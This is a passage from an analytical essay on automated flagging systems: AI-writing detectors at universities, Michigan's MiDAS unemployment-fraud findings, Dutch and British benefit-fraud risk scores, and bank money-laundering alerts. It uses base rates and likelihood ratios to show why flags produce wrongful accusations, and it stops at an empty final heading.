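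According to the ABA Journal, the University at Buffalo accused a senior in April 2025 of using AI on three assignments, on the basis of Turnitin's findings. She proved that she had not, then started a petition against the detector that gathered more than 1,000 signatures. If something in a student's ordinary style sets off the detector, the second and third flags add almost nothing to the first. If errors were instead independent, with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1%, each flag would multiply the odds of guilt by 85, and three together would multiply them by about 600,000. The university said that it never relies on the software alone and that instructors "must have additional evidence" to meet its standard of proof, the preponderance of evidence (more likely than not).

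In July 2025, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales, published summaries of four cases about alleged AI use. Aformeziem describes three of them in *Catching the wrong students*. One student told a panel that they had used Google to look up synonyms because English was not their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The OIA partly upheld the complaint, noting among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native writers. In another case, the university did not show an international student the evidence before an oral examination and dismissed their use of Grammarly without explanation. The OIA upheld that complaint in full.

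The remaining student, who is autistic, received a penalty and was later cleared. The same software had flagged an earlier paper by the student, which the university had found to be human-written as well. That finding should have made staff more cautious about the second flag, because it suggested that the student's writing style triggers the detector. Four summaries chosen for publication can't show how often panels go wrong, but the synonym case is a clear example of anchoring, in which people who have already reached a verdict read an innocent explanation as a confession.

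To test how well staff can judge essays without a detector score, Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero, on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers' ratings would put the AI essay higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. GPTZero had classified as AI-written about 67.8% of the essays that officers placed on the AI side of the scale. Because the sample was half AI, this corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 8 for the independent reviewer in the earlier worked example.

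The officers never saw a detector's score, so the experiment does not show how much a score would have swayed them. It suggests that a marker who rereads a flagged essay and finds that it "sounds like AI" adds very little evidence. Even a ratio of 2 is optimistic for that marker, because the marker and the software probably rely on some of the same clues. Drafts, version histories and a conversation about the argument are better checks because they do not depend on style.

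### Keeping or dropping the detector

After Washington State announced that it was cancelling Turnitin's AI detector, faculty members objected through the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. They pointed out that the rules already banned relying on the detector alone, so the university was cancelling it largely because of uses it did not allow. Some had treated a flag as a reason to compare a paper with the student's earlier writing or look for firmer evidence. The objectors worried most about writing-heavy online courses, where an instructor may have few other ways to notice a problem. The reply acknowledged that faculty generally don't rely on the detector alone, but cited false positives, student complaints and the peer institutions that had stopped using such software.

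The strongest argument for keeping a detector seems to be that people would still suspect essays without one. According to figures from the admissions experiment, the officers placed roughly a third of the human essays on the AI side of the scale, whereas GPTZero's strict setting wrongly flagged less than 1% of early essays. The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether GPTZero classed the essay as AI-written. An applicant can't appeal against such a suspicion if nobody records it. The programme did not screen essays or formally punish AI use, yet each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission, after adjustment for hundreds of other characteristics.

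Part of the case for dropping detectors is that instructors may bring cases based on a flag alone even when the rules forbid it, as happened at Washington State. Students there could not see the score before their instructor did, so they had no chance to raise a problem first. Students also can't do much to rebut a score that the detector company itself cannot fully explain. Aformeziem wants universities to suspend detectors as primary evidence until independent researchers have validated them, and to move towards staged submissions and oral defences. These would test a student's knowledge more directly but take more staff time.

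Both sides usually understate how hard it is to decide whether a flag alone could ever justify a penalty. With a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1%, one flag makes AI authorship more likely than not whenever the base rate is above about 1.2%. By that calculation, a flag alone would meet Buffalo's standard of proof in most courses today. But the probability that the same flagged essay is AI-written is 96% in a course where 20% of the papers are AI-written and 63% where 2% are, so the verdict would depend heavily on what other students did. Many people find that unfair in a disciplinary case, even if it is sound as a forecast. This objection does not apply to using the flag to decide which students to ask for drafts.

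Universities could resubmit assignments they hold from before ChatGPT to Turnitin, since any flag on these would almost certainly be false. This would let a university measure the false-positive rate on its own students' writing, broken down by department and first language, much as Isley and colleagues did with admissions essays. It could also record what instructors found when they followed up each flag, including in cases they dropped.

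## Michigan's automated unemployment-fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software act on its own flags, whereas at the universities a member of staff had to act on a flag before it could harm a student. The $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared records, sent out questionnaires, recorded findings of fraud and started collecting money from claimants, often without any employee looking at the case. The state later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them.

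### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

According to Judge Alice Batchelder's partial dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), a federal appeal over the system, a case usually began when a former employer disputed a claim or when MiDAS found that someone had received benefits in a quarter for which an employer had also reported wages. Employers reported wages by quarter, but people claim benefits by week, so MiDAS divided each quarterly total by 13. Someone who claimed benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March would appear to have earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks on benefits. Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014.

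MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they used an online account and 14 days if they used the post, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020). The form did not state why the agency suspected them, or that failing to reply would count as fraud.

The first of the two questions was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and answering "no" had no effect. The second was "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", and none of the eight available answers allowed a claimant to say that they had simply been eligible.

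| Claimant's response to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |
| Needed the money, or someone else had certified or filed the claim | Fraud |
| Had not yet been paid, gave net instead of gross pay, misunderstood the reporting rules, or thought the employer would report | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | Case left the automatic process |

The US Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings came after people failed to reply. They could have many innocent reasons for this. MiDAS searched back through six years of records and sent letters to the last address on file, and the post office returned thousands of them as undeliverable. People who had chosen email got a generic message telling them to check an account that many had stopped using when their benefits ended.

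If the agency found fraud, the claimant had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, with interest at 1% a month. Most states charged a penalty of 10% to 15%, according to Stephen Geskey, a former director of the agency. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose former employer said she had quit voluntarily, was billed $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. The notices gave a phone number for questions, but the state's Auditor General found that more than 90% of calls to it went unanswered.

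### What the reviews found

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. It comes from a first review in 2016, in which 20,965 of 22,427 findings turned out not to involve fraud (Michigan Building Trades, 2017, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*). Later court opinions attribute this review to the Auditor General, but according to a Guardian report archived by the AI Incident Database, the unemployment agency did it.

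Those cases, all decided by computer alone, were only part of the total. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, May 2017) gave interim results for cases in which staff had played some part. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, August 11, 2017) gave the final figures.

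| Review | How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Interim, May 2017 | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final reversal rate for findings made wholly by computer is therefore 85%, not 93%. If the 40,195 cases include all the cases from the first review, the state reversed about 74% of the others.

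Precision was about 15% for findings made by the computer alone and 56% for those where an investigator took part. The reviews give no false-positive rate because they did not report how many honest claimants' records MiDAS searched.

The Talent Investment Agency said that in most cases where a fraud finding was reversed, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

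Some of the reversed findings may have been correct. In 2017, reviewers reversed any finding that rested on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers did not. Conversely, some of the findings that the state upheld may concern innocent people whom the reviewers never reached. A claimant's silence had counted as guilt in 2014, and in the interim review, 15% of reversals came about because staff contacted the claimant and learned something new. The reversal rates therefore estimate the share of findings the state could not support, which is close to, but not the same as, the share that were wrong.

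### What the investigators added

The drop in the error rate from 85% to 44% measures the benefit of human review only if both groups of cases were equally likely to involve fraud when MiDAS flagged them. If 15% of each group did, the investigators would have raised the odds of fraud from 15:85 to 56:44, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 7. The independent reviewer in the first section's example had a similar ratio of 8.

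But the two groups probably were not alike. The automatic process dealt with people who did not reply, while ticking "Other" took a claimant out of it. The investigators may therefore have received more cases with an explanation to read, or more suspicious ones. If 56% of their cases involved fraud from the start, they could have confirmed every one and produced the same figures. The reviews can't settle this, because they covered only findings of fraud and left out cases in which an investigator cleared the claimant.

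It is also unclear what "staff involvement" meant. The agency put the number of such cases at about 28,000 in May 2017 and at 22,589 in August. Court records show that employees opened both of Cole's cases, but the computer then moved each one from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but her file shows the computer making those status changes, seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

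The figures show that involving staff did not correct the flags' errors. In the interim review, averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 findings, which was a third of all the staff-involved findings reviewed by then. Asking the employer which weeks the person had worked could have revealed the problem, or at least that there was no answer. Instead, employees treated the software's average as the person's actual wages.

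The district court found that when staff decided a case themselves, they could use the same decision rules as MiDAS, which treated a failure to respond as fraud. Staff who applied those rules to the system's evidence were rubber-stamping, even if they completed many of the steps by hand. In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appear beside every step but one. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where, she testified, she no longer lived, and a later notice to that address came back undelivered. She phoned in December 2014 and updated her address. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and 17 days after the call it issued a finding of fraud. She won her appeal in 2017.

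CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that advised the agency, had proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner review them. Even this plan favoured agreement with the system, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree but not to agree.

### Why a mismatch is weak evidence of fraud

Nearly everyone who hides wages while claiming benefits will produce a mismatch in the records, so such a check has high sensitivity. But many honest people produce a mismatch too. Because the check averages wages over the quarter, it flags people who use unemployment insurance as intended, by claiming benefits, finding a job and then stopping their claim, if they do all this within the same quarter.

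In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 claimants hide wages, and 300 of the other 980 honestly start a job before the quarter ends. Averaging wages over the quarter flags all 320, so only 6% of the flags are correct. The method flags 100% of those who hide wages and 31% of those who don't, a likelihood ratio of about 3.

The questionnaire was supposed to be the second test. If 70% of the people in both groups fail to reply, 14 guilty and 210 innocent people are left, so only 6% of them are guilty. If the guilty are somewhat more likely to stay silent, at 80%, the figure rises to 7%. Silence is informative only if innocent people would normally have answered, which requires them to receive the letter, understand the accusation and know what happens if they ignore it.

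Even a real overpayment does not prove intent to defraud. Someone who reports take-home pay instead of gross pay creates the same discrepancy as someone who lies about their earnings. The district court noted that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether a claimant had intentionally misled the agency. MiDAS inferred intent from the discrepancy and from a tick-box answer or the lack of one.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major problem with importing data into MiDAS. As a result, the system often produced accusations without all the information it needed. The missing data would have added false flags, but fixing the import problem would not have made silence or averaged wages better evidence of fraud.

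### Who paid for mistakes

A penalty of four times the benefits calls for strong evidence under the cost rule for thresholds. Some of the agency's staff seem to have felt this. CSG reported that they were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too punitive for the claimant. It advised the agency to "reverse" that culture, though the reluctance was a sensible response to the size of the penalty.

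A correct fraud finding on a $1,000 overpayment entitled the agency to as much as $5,000 plus interest, and so did a wrong one unless the claimant appealed in time. Only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud findings, or 7%, were resolved on appeal. An agency that considered only its own finances would have found it worthwhile to pursue even very doubtful cases.

It is less clear whether money drove the policy. Batchelder notes that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS, and a lawyer for some claimants accused the state of "balancing the books" at the expense of the jobless. But the fund's growth does not show how much of the money came from false findings, or that anyone designed the rules to raise revenue. In the interim review, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases, often because it had not collected any of the penalty. After the final review,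 refunds totalled more than $20.8 million.

The burden of proof probably mattered more. Normally the agency would have had to prove fraud, and an unanswered letter would have left the case unproven. Under MiDAS the claimant had to disprove an accusation that the letter did not explain. A mismatch and no reply were enough for a fraud finding, which lowered the effective threshold almost to that of the flag itself. Geskey, a lawyer, testified that he had recommended against these rules and wanted findings to rest on "competent material and substantial evidence".

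The agency did receive warnings from the few appeals that people made. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), judges affirmed 8% of the agency's fraud findings on appeal, compared with 21% of its other decisions. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 8% rate can't be assumed to hold for everyone. But it was low enough to justify checking a random sample of the findings that nobody had appealed. That check would have revealed the problem long before the 2016 review.

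### Lawsuits and legal changes

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. According to a 2021 district court ruling, a federal official warned her in September 2015 that the agency had to investigate fully and let the claimant respond before finding fraud. She replied that the agency could find no such restriction in the rules. In November, the Department of Labor formally concluded that the practice violated federal law, and it later disallowed averaging quarterly wages.

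In February 2017, the state announced a settlement in a first federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*. Michigan agreed to suspend collection on the automated findings and to review them. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agreement also codified practices the agency had adopted after August 2015. The legislature later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and the period for issuing fraud findings fell from six years to three. The ban addresses the lack of human review, but Davison's case shows that an employee can satisfy it without adding new evidence.

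Claimants who sought compensation had mixed results. Grant Bauserman protested a $19,910 demand on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. It later declared its findings void and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their right to due process under the Michigan constitution and no other adequate remedy exists. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of affected workers at about 40,000.

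The claimants fared worse in federal court. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) allowed their due-process claim to proceed, but the district court then refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. In June 2023, the appeals court ruled 2–1 that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune. The majority accepted that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". But it reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a right to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. Batchelder, dissenting, would have let a jury decide, because she thought the harm occurred when the agency issued the finding. Claims against the consultant and the software company were still pending then.

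MiDAS stayed in use without automatic fraud decisions, and during the pandemic it contributed to the opposite error, missed fraud. In its reply to a state audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that nobody had programmed MiDAS to handle intentional misrepresentation on eligibility questions specific to the federal emergency programmes. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 99.9% of them after manual review, but this figure does not measure how many staff decided correctly. The agency has since awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the system, according to Bridge Michigan, and in December 2023 it still described the replacement as yet to come.

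## Benefit-fraud risk scores in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch tax authority and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used software to choose which benefit claims staff should check, whereas Michigan's MiDAS software made findings of fraud by itself. A false flag does little harm if staff check the claim quickly and fairly. But the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

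### How the Dutch model selected parents

The Dutch government refunds part of the cost of childcare to parents who work or study, from a third for high-income families to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the exact amount afterwards, so a mistake can leave a family with a large debt. In 2013 it began using a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications before it paid them. The director of its benefits department told investigators that the aim was to spare parents large repayments.

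*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the tax authority's risk model for childcare benefit worked. The model compared each application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and only an application that matched several indicators could score highly. Each month, staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores. The tax authority itself said that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

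A quota like this fixes the number of flags but not how strong the evidence for each flag must be. If incorrect applications become rarer, the model still sends 100 cases to staff, and fewer of them will be incorrect. This may well have happened, because the tax authority told the investigators that public information and a better application form had reduced the number of incorrect applications.

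The staff who handled these cases could not see which indicators had produced the score, so they had to search the whole file for something wrong. If they had known, for example, that an application scored highly because the nursery was far from the family's home, they could have asked about the distance and perhaps settled the matter in one phone call.

Hiding the reasons for a score from staff also made it easy for them to count the same clue twice. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff also looked at nationality when they checked an application, because a foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence. An employee who found a foreign nationality suspicious could not know that the score already included it.

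The score estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, and incorrect applications are much more common than fraudulent ones. Yet staff could label a parent a fraudster however minor the error, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Amnesty also says that selection immediately led to suspended payments. The data protection authority says more cautiously that selection could delay a new or changed payment until an employee approved it, after which the parent received the arrears. Staff often requested more evidence, but parents who asked what was missing frequently got no answer.

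The data protection authority found that the model had used the citizenship indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and judged this discriminatory. The tax authority replied that foreign nationality alone could never produce a high score. It dropped the indicator when retraining showed that citizenship no longer helped to predict errors. The government later told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, but Amnesty rejected this argument. The state secretary for finance had already endorsed the data protection authority's conclusions, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The data protection authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million over the nationality data, the Dutch magazine Computable reported.

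According to figures from Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the odds that the model would select a person were 8.4 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others in 2014, and 5.7 times as high in 2018. These ratios alone do not show how many of the additional flags were wrong.

### An invented base rate

The best-known number in the affair, "80/20", comes from a different part of the tax authority's work. In 2013 the authority set up a team known as CAF to pursue organisers of large-scale benefit fraud. When the team suspected a childcare provider, the authority could stop the benefits of all the parents who used that provider before looking at any of them individually.

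Senior officials knew that this would affect innocent parents. In 2015 they made a note to inform politicians of the "dilemma" of a group approach that was "80% wrong/20% right", and of its impact on the 20%. The note stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of the parliamentary inquiry, found that the ratio was an assumption with no figures behind it.

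An invented base rate can mislead an official as badly as a neglected one. Suppose a parent under suspicion sends in documents that honest parents are five times as likely as dishonest ones to be able to produce. An official who assumes that 80% of such parents are guilty starts with odds of 4 to 1. Applying Bayes' rule correctly, the official reduces these to 4 to 5, a 44% probability of guilt. If only 10% of the group are really guilty, the probability should be about 2%, so the official still suspects a parent who is almost certainly honest.

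The Tweede Kamer inquiry describes staff who reasoned in roughly this way. The CAF team's weekly reports show that its members thought it unlikely that parents were acting in good faith and could prove their claims. In the CAF 11 case, which involved 232 families, the team consulted fraud investigators and prosecutors and concluded that the childcare provider had not committed fraud. That removed the main reason to suspect the provider's customers, but the tax authority still treated them as potential fraudsters.

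Even if the 80% had been accurate, about 46 of those 232 families would have been innocent. By the cost rule in the first section, stopping everyone's benefits would make sense only if stopping an innocent family's benefits were less than four times as bad as continuing to pay a guilty one. That is hard to believe, because some families could no longer pay their rent or mortgage and lost their homes.

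The tax authority's strict rules could also have made the 80% look true. It could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a partly unpaid parental contribution. A project proposal at the social affairs ministry from around the same time said that most childminding agencies and parents had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets. If so, an official who looked hard enough would find an error in most files, and each error would seem to confirm the suspicion. The share of parents with faulty paperwork may have been close to 80% while the share who committed fraud was far lower.

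In one investigation, the tax authority did have figures that should have made it more careful. A fraud alert concerned 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, and officials then investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Even if everyone named in the alert was guilty, they were at most 2.5% of those investigated.

Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority also decided that 25,000 to 35,000 people owed it money through "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from a repayment plan adjusted to their income. In a later review of a sample of these decisions, the government found 94% unjustified by the standards of 2020. This shows that the tax authority could rarely support its claims about parents' intentions. It does not show that the 80% figure should have been 6%, because the sample was not limited to the group investigations, and a decision also counted as unjustified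 if officials had recorded or explained their reasons badly.

A memo from February 2016 suggests how officials might have reached such decisions. It proposed automatically giving the label to anyone who had to repay more than €3,000, so that staff could deal quickly with 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal, although Amnesty describes it as actual practice. The size of a debt is poor evidence of intent here, because the poorest families received the highest benefits and so had the most to repay.

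The tax authority also had a financial reason to err on the side of suspicion. It received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that amount every year by reducing undue benefit payments. Managers in the benefits department used this target to guide their decisions until 2019.

### Housing benefit: from 64% to 37%

In Britain, councils pay housing benefit to help tenants on low incomes with their rent. DWP gives every recipient a risk score, as Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* explains, and councils review the claims with high scores. According to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the score takes account of age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy, and does not use machine learning. To review a claim, council staff ask the claimant for evidence and recalculate the benefit if something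 has changed.

DWP introduced the system after a pilot in which 64% of the claims flagged as high risk had the wrong award. The campaign group Big Brother Watch later used a freedom of information request to find out how the system had performed in normal use.

| Period | Flagged claims with a wrong award | Flagged claims with a correct award |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 64% | 36% |
| 2020–21 | 37% | 63% |
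| 2021–22 | 34% | 66% |
| 2022–23 | 37% | 63% |

The widespread reports that two thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate are therefore about right, but the remaining third includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) puts the number of innocent people reviewed at hundreds of thousands every year, but the Guardian's figure is just over 200,000 in three years, or roughly 67,000 a year. At the precision in the table, 200,000 false flags imply about 310,000 reviews in total, of which about 110,000 found a wrong award.

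### Why precision can fall after a pilot

When the share of flagged claims that were wrong fell from 64% to 37%, the odds of such an error fell by about two-thirds, from 16:9 to about 10:17. This could have happened because wrong awards became rarer, the score became worse at picking them out, or councils began to review claims with lower scores.

There is some evidence that councils reviewed claims with lower scores. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative frequently asked questions* told councils to consider moving on to the next-highest scores if they had fewer high-risk cases than they had funding to review. Suppose a council has money for 300 reviews but only 100 claims as suspicious as those in the pilot. If 64% of those 100 claims and 24% of the next 200 have wrong awards, the overall precision is 37% because the threshold is lower, even though the model works exactly as it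 did in the pilot.

The pilot may also have made the risk score look more effective than it was. Designers tend to keep the indicators that worked best on the data they had, and some of those will have worked by luck. The pilot's claimants may have differed from those in the rest of the country, or its reviewers may have looked harder for errors.

Precision stayed between 34% and 37% for three years, which fits better with a single difference between the pilot and normal use, such as a lower threshold or an unrepresentative pilot. If councils' corrections had been leaving fewer wrong claims for the model to find, precision should have kept falling. A temporary effect of the pandemic, which began just before the first of those years, also fits less well, because precision was no higher in the third. Publishing the precision for each range of scores would help to show whether the threshold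 or the pilot was responsible.

### Reviewing a claim and suspending it

At a precision of 37%, a review is worthwhile if missing a wrong award is at least 1.7 times as bad as reviewing a correct one. Reviews easily meet this condition for the government's finances. In 2021–22, when precision was 34%, each pound spent on reviews saved £2.71. If the average saving per wrong award stayed the same, reviews would still break even at a precision of about 13%. The Guardian put the cost of the reviews that saved nothing at £4.4 million, or about £22 for each of the 200,000 false flags.

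These sums leave out the claimants' time and worry. Even so, one correct flag in three seems enough to justify asking someone for documents, but it does not justify stopping their rent money, because a wrongful suspension does far more harm.

The boundary is less clear in practice. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, a notice for 2026/27, tells claimants that being selected for a review does not mean the council suspects them. But it also warns that the council will suspend the claim of anyone who does not complete the review within a month. The suspension then depends on a missing reply, which was poor evidence in Michigan too, though Test Valley at least warns claimants and does not treat silence as fraud. At DWP's request, the council is reviewing only pension-age claims this year, so the precision figures from 2020–23 may not apply to them.

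DWP could not comment on the Guardian's findings because an election was under way. In its defence, the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, had examined algorithms at a sample of 11 councils in 2023 and found no evidence that they harmed claimants. DWP had also stopped routinely suspending claims flagged by a separate AI fraud detector after complaints from claimants and elected representatives.

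The housing-benefit reviews have continued. DWP's *Housing Benefit operational information performance support and engagement*, a circular for 2025–26, confirms their funding and describes an indicator that compares the benefit reductions each council makes with an expected amount. Councils get no credit on this indicator for confirming that a flagged claim was correct, although it is not a savings target like the Dutch one.

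### The Universal Credit advances model

People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model scores each request, and an employee must approve or refuse those it rates high risk before DWP pays.

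DWP's employees, like the Dutch ones, do not learn why the model selected a case, but DWP also hides whether the model selected it at all. According to DWP's official record of December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff see no risk rating, and DWP mixes randomly chosen requests in with the flagged ones. Dutch staff knew that each case was among the riskiest of the month, which could prejudice them. British staff have less reason to assume that something is wrong, although they also don't know where to look first. This depends on how many random requests DWP adds, because if they make up only a few per cent of the cases, staff can reasonably guess that the model selected the rest.

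The random requests also give DWP an estimate of the base rate, which the Dutch officials lacked. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment from July 2025, reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. Staff judge the cases without knowing which the model selected and which were picked at random, so this is decent evidence that the model helps.

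The precision of the flags depends on the base rate as well as on the threefold improvement over random selection. If staff would refuse 5% of random requests as fraudulent, about 15% of the flagged ones are "correct" and 85% are legitimate. At a base rate of 20%, precision would be 60%. Because DWP counts a flag as correct whenever an employee refuses the advance, the comparison also cannot show whether the refusals were right.

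DWP's main defence is that a person always makes the decision and that mistakes do little harm. The median wait for flagged requests that staff approve is at most about a day longer than for requests that go through automatically. Before DWP introduced the model, every claimant had to attend an interview to get an advance. These are good arguments for a review. But the median doesn't show how long the longest delays are, and it leaves out honest people whose requests staff refused. They can appeal or apply again, but the advance is meant for people who need money before their first payment.

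### What the fairness checks found

An earlier internal analysis had found that the advances model treated people differently depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information rules, and that DWP had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. DWP then promised to publish its analyses, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

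The July 2025 assessment compares how often the model flags each group with how often staff then refuse the advance. The model was more likely to flag people under 35 than those aged 35 to 44, and its flags for the younger group were also more likely to be correct. In other age groups, the model flagged people more often but was right less often, and DWP acknowledged that it was not working as well as expected for those groups.

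The model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but its flags were correct about equally often for both groups. (The document's closing summary describes the flags for non-UK nationals as less often correct, which contradicts its own results.) Suppose the model flags 50 of 1,000 British applicants and 100 of 1,000 foreign ones, and 30% of the flags in each group are correct. The equal accuracy supports DWP, but 70 legitimate foreign applicants have to wait for a check, compared with 35 British ones, which supports the critics.

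DWP concluded that concern about discrimination was minimal, but decided to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes the same model as "riddled with algorithmic bias" and accuses DWP of going to court to keep details of its risks secret. DWP could assess only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged applicants had answered its equality questions. The published analysis therefore doesn't show whether the model treats ethnic groups differently.

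In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported on classified information that DWP had shown it. IMA (2026) accepted that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is an important difference from the Dutch model, but a model can still flag foreigners more often because of other characteristics they are more likely to have.

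The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 extends automated flagging to bank accounts by letting DWP require banks to look for benefit recipients whose accounts suggest they break the eligibility rules, for example by having too much in savings. The government has promised that a person will make any decision that follows. That rules out a system like Michigan's, but people also made the decisions in the Dutch cases. The promise will protect claimants only if the person deciding can see what the bank found, hears the claimant's explanation and keeps the payments running in the meantime.

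## Money-laundering alerts at banks

Banks monitor customers' payments for signs of money laundering (moving criminal money in ways that hide its origin) and call their flags alerts. Flagged students and benefit claimants usually find out that someone suspects them, but American law forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported. The customer therefore can't correct a mistake, and the bank rarely learns whether it made one.

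### From an alert to an investigation

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, describes how transaction monitoring normally works. Software checks transactions against rules, or "scenarios", such as a limit on the total a customer can transfer within five days, and raises an alert when a transaction meets a rule's conditions. An analyst then reviews the alert and closes it, escalates it for further investigation or files a suspicious-activity report.

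These reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps them in a database for investigators to search. Even without proof, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect, for example, that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no lawful purpose.

The best-known figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 19 large and midsize American banks. The institute represents banks, which want lighter reporting rules. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives official figures for the year to September 2025.

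| Stage | 19 banks, 2017 | All US filers, fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | about 16 million | not published |
| Suspicious-activity reports | over 640,000 | 4.8 million |
| Use by investigators | inquiries about 4% of reports (median bank) | 63.9 million database searches |

The 19 banks filed about one report for every 25 alerts. This ratio only approximates the share of alerts that led to a report, because one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with a tip from a bank employee. The consultancy EY (2018) surveyed banks in Europe and neighbouring regions and found that the share of their alerts that led to a report had not improved since 2014.

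Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million of the 4.105 million suspicious activity reports in calendar year 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Other businesses filed the rest. The 4.105 million total is well below FinCEN's 4.8 million. The periods covered differ by three months, which can hardly explain the gap, so the two figures probably count filings differently.

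### Why the counts don't give precision

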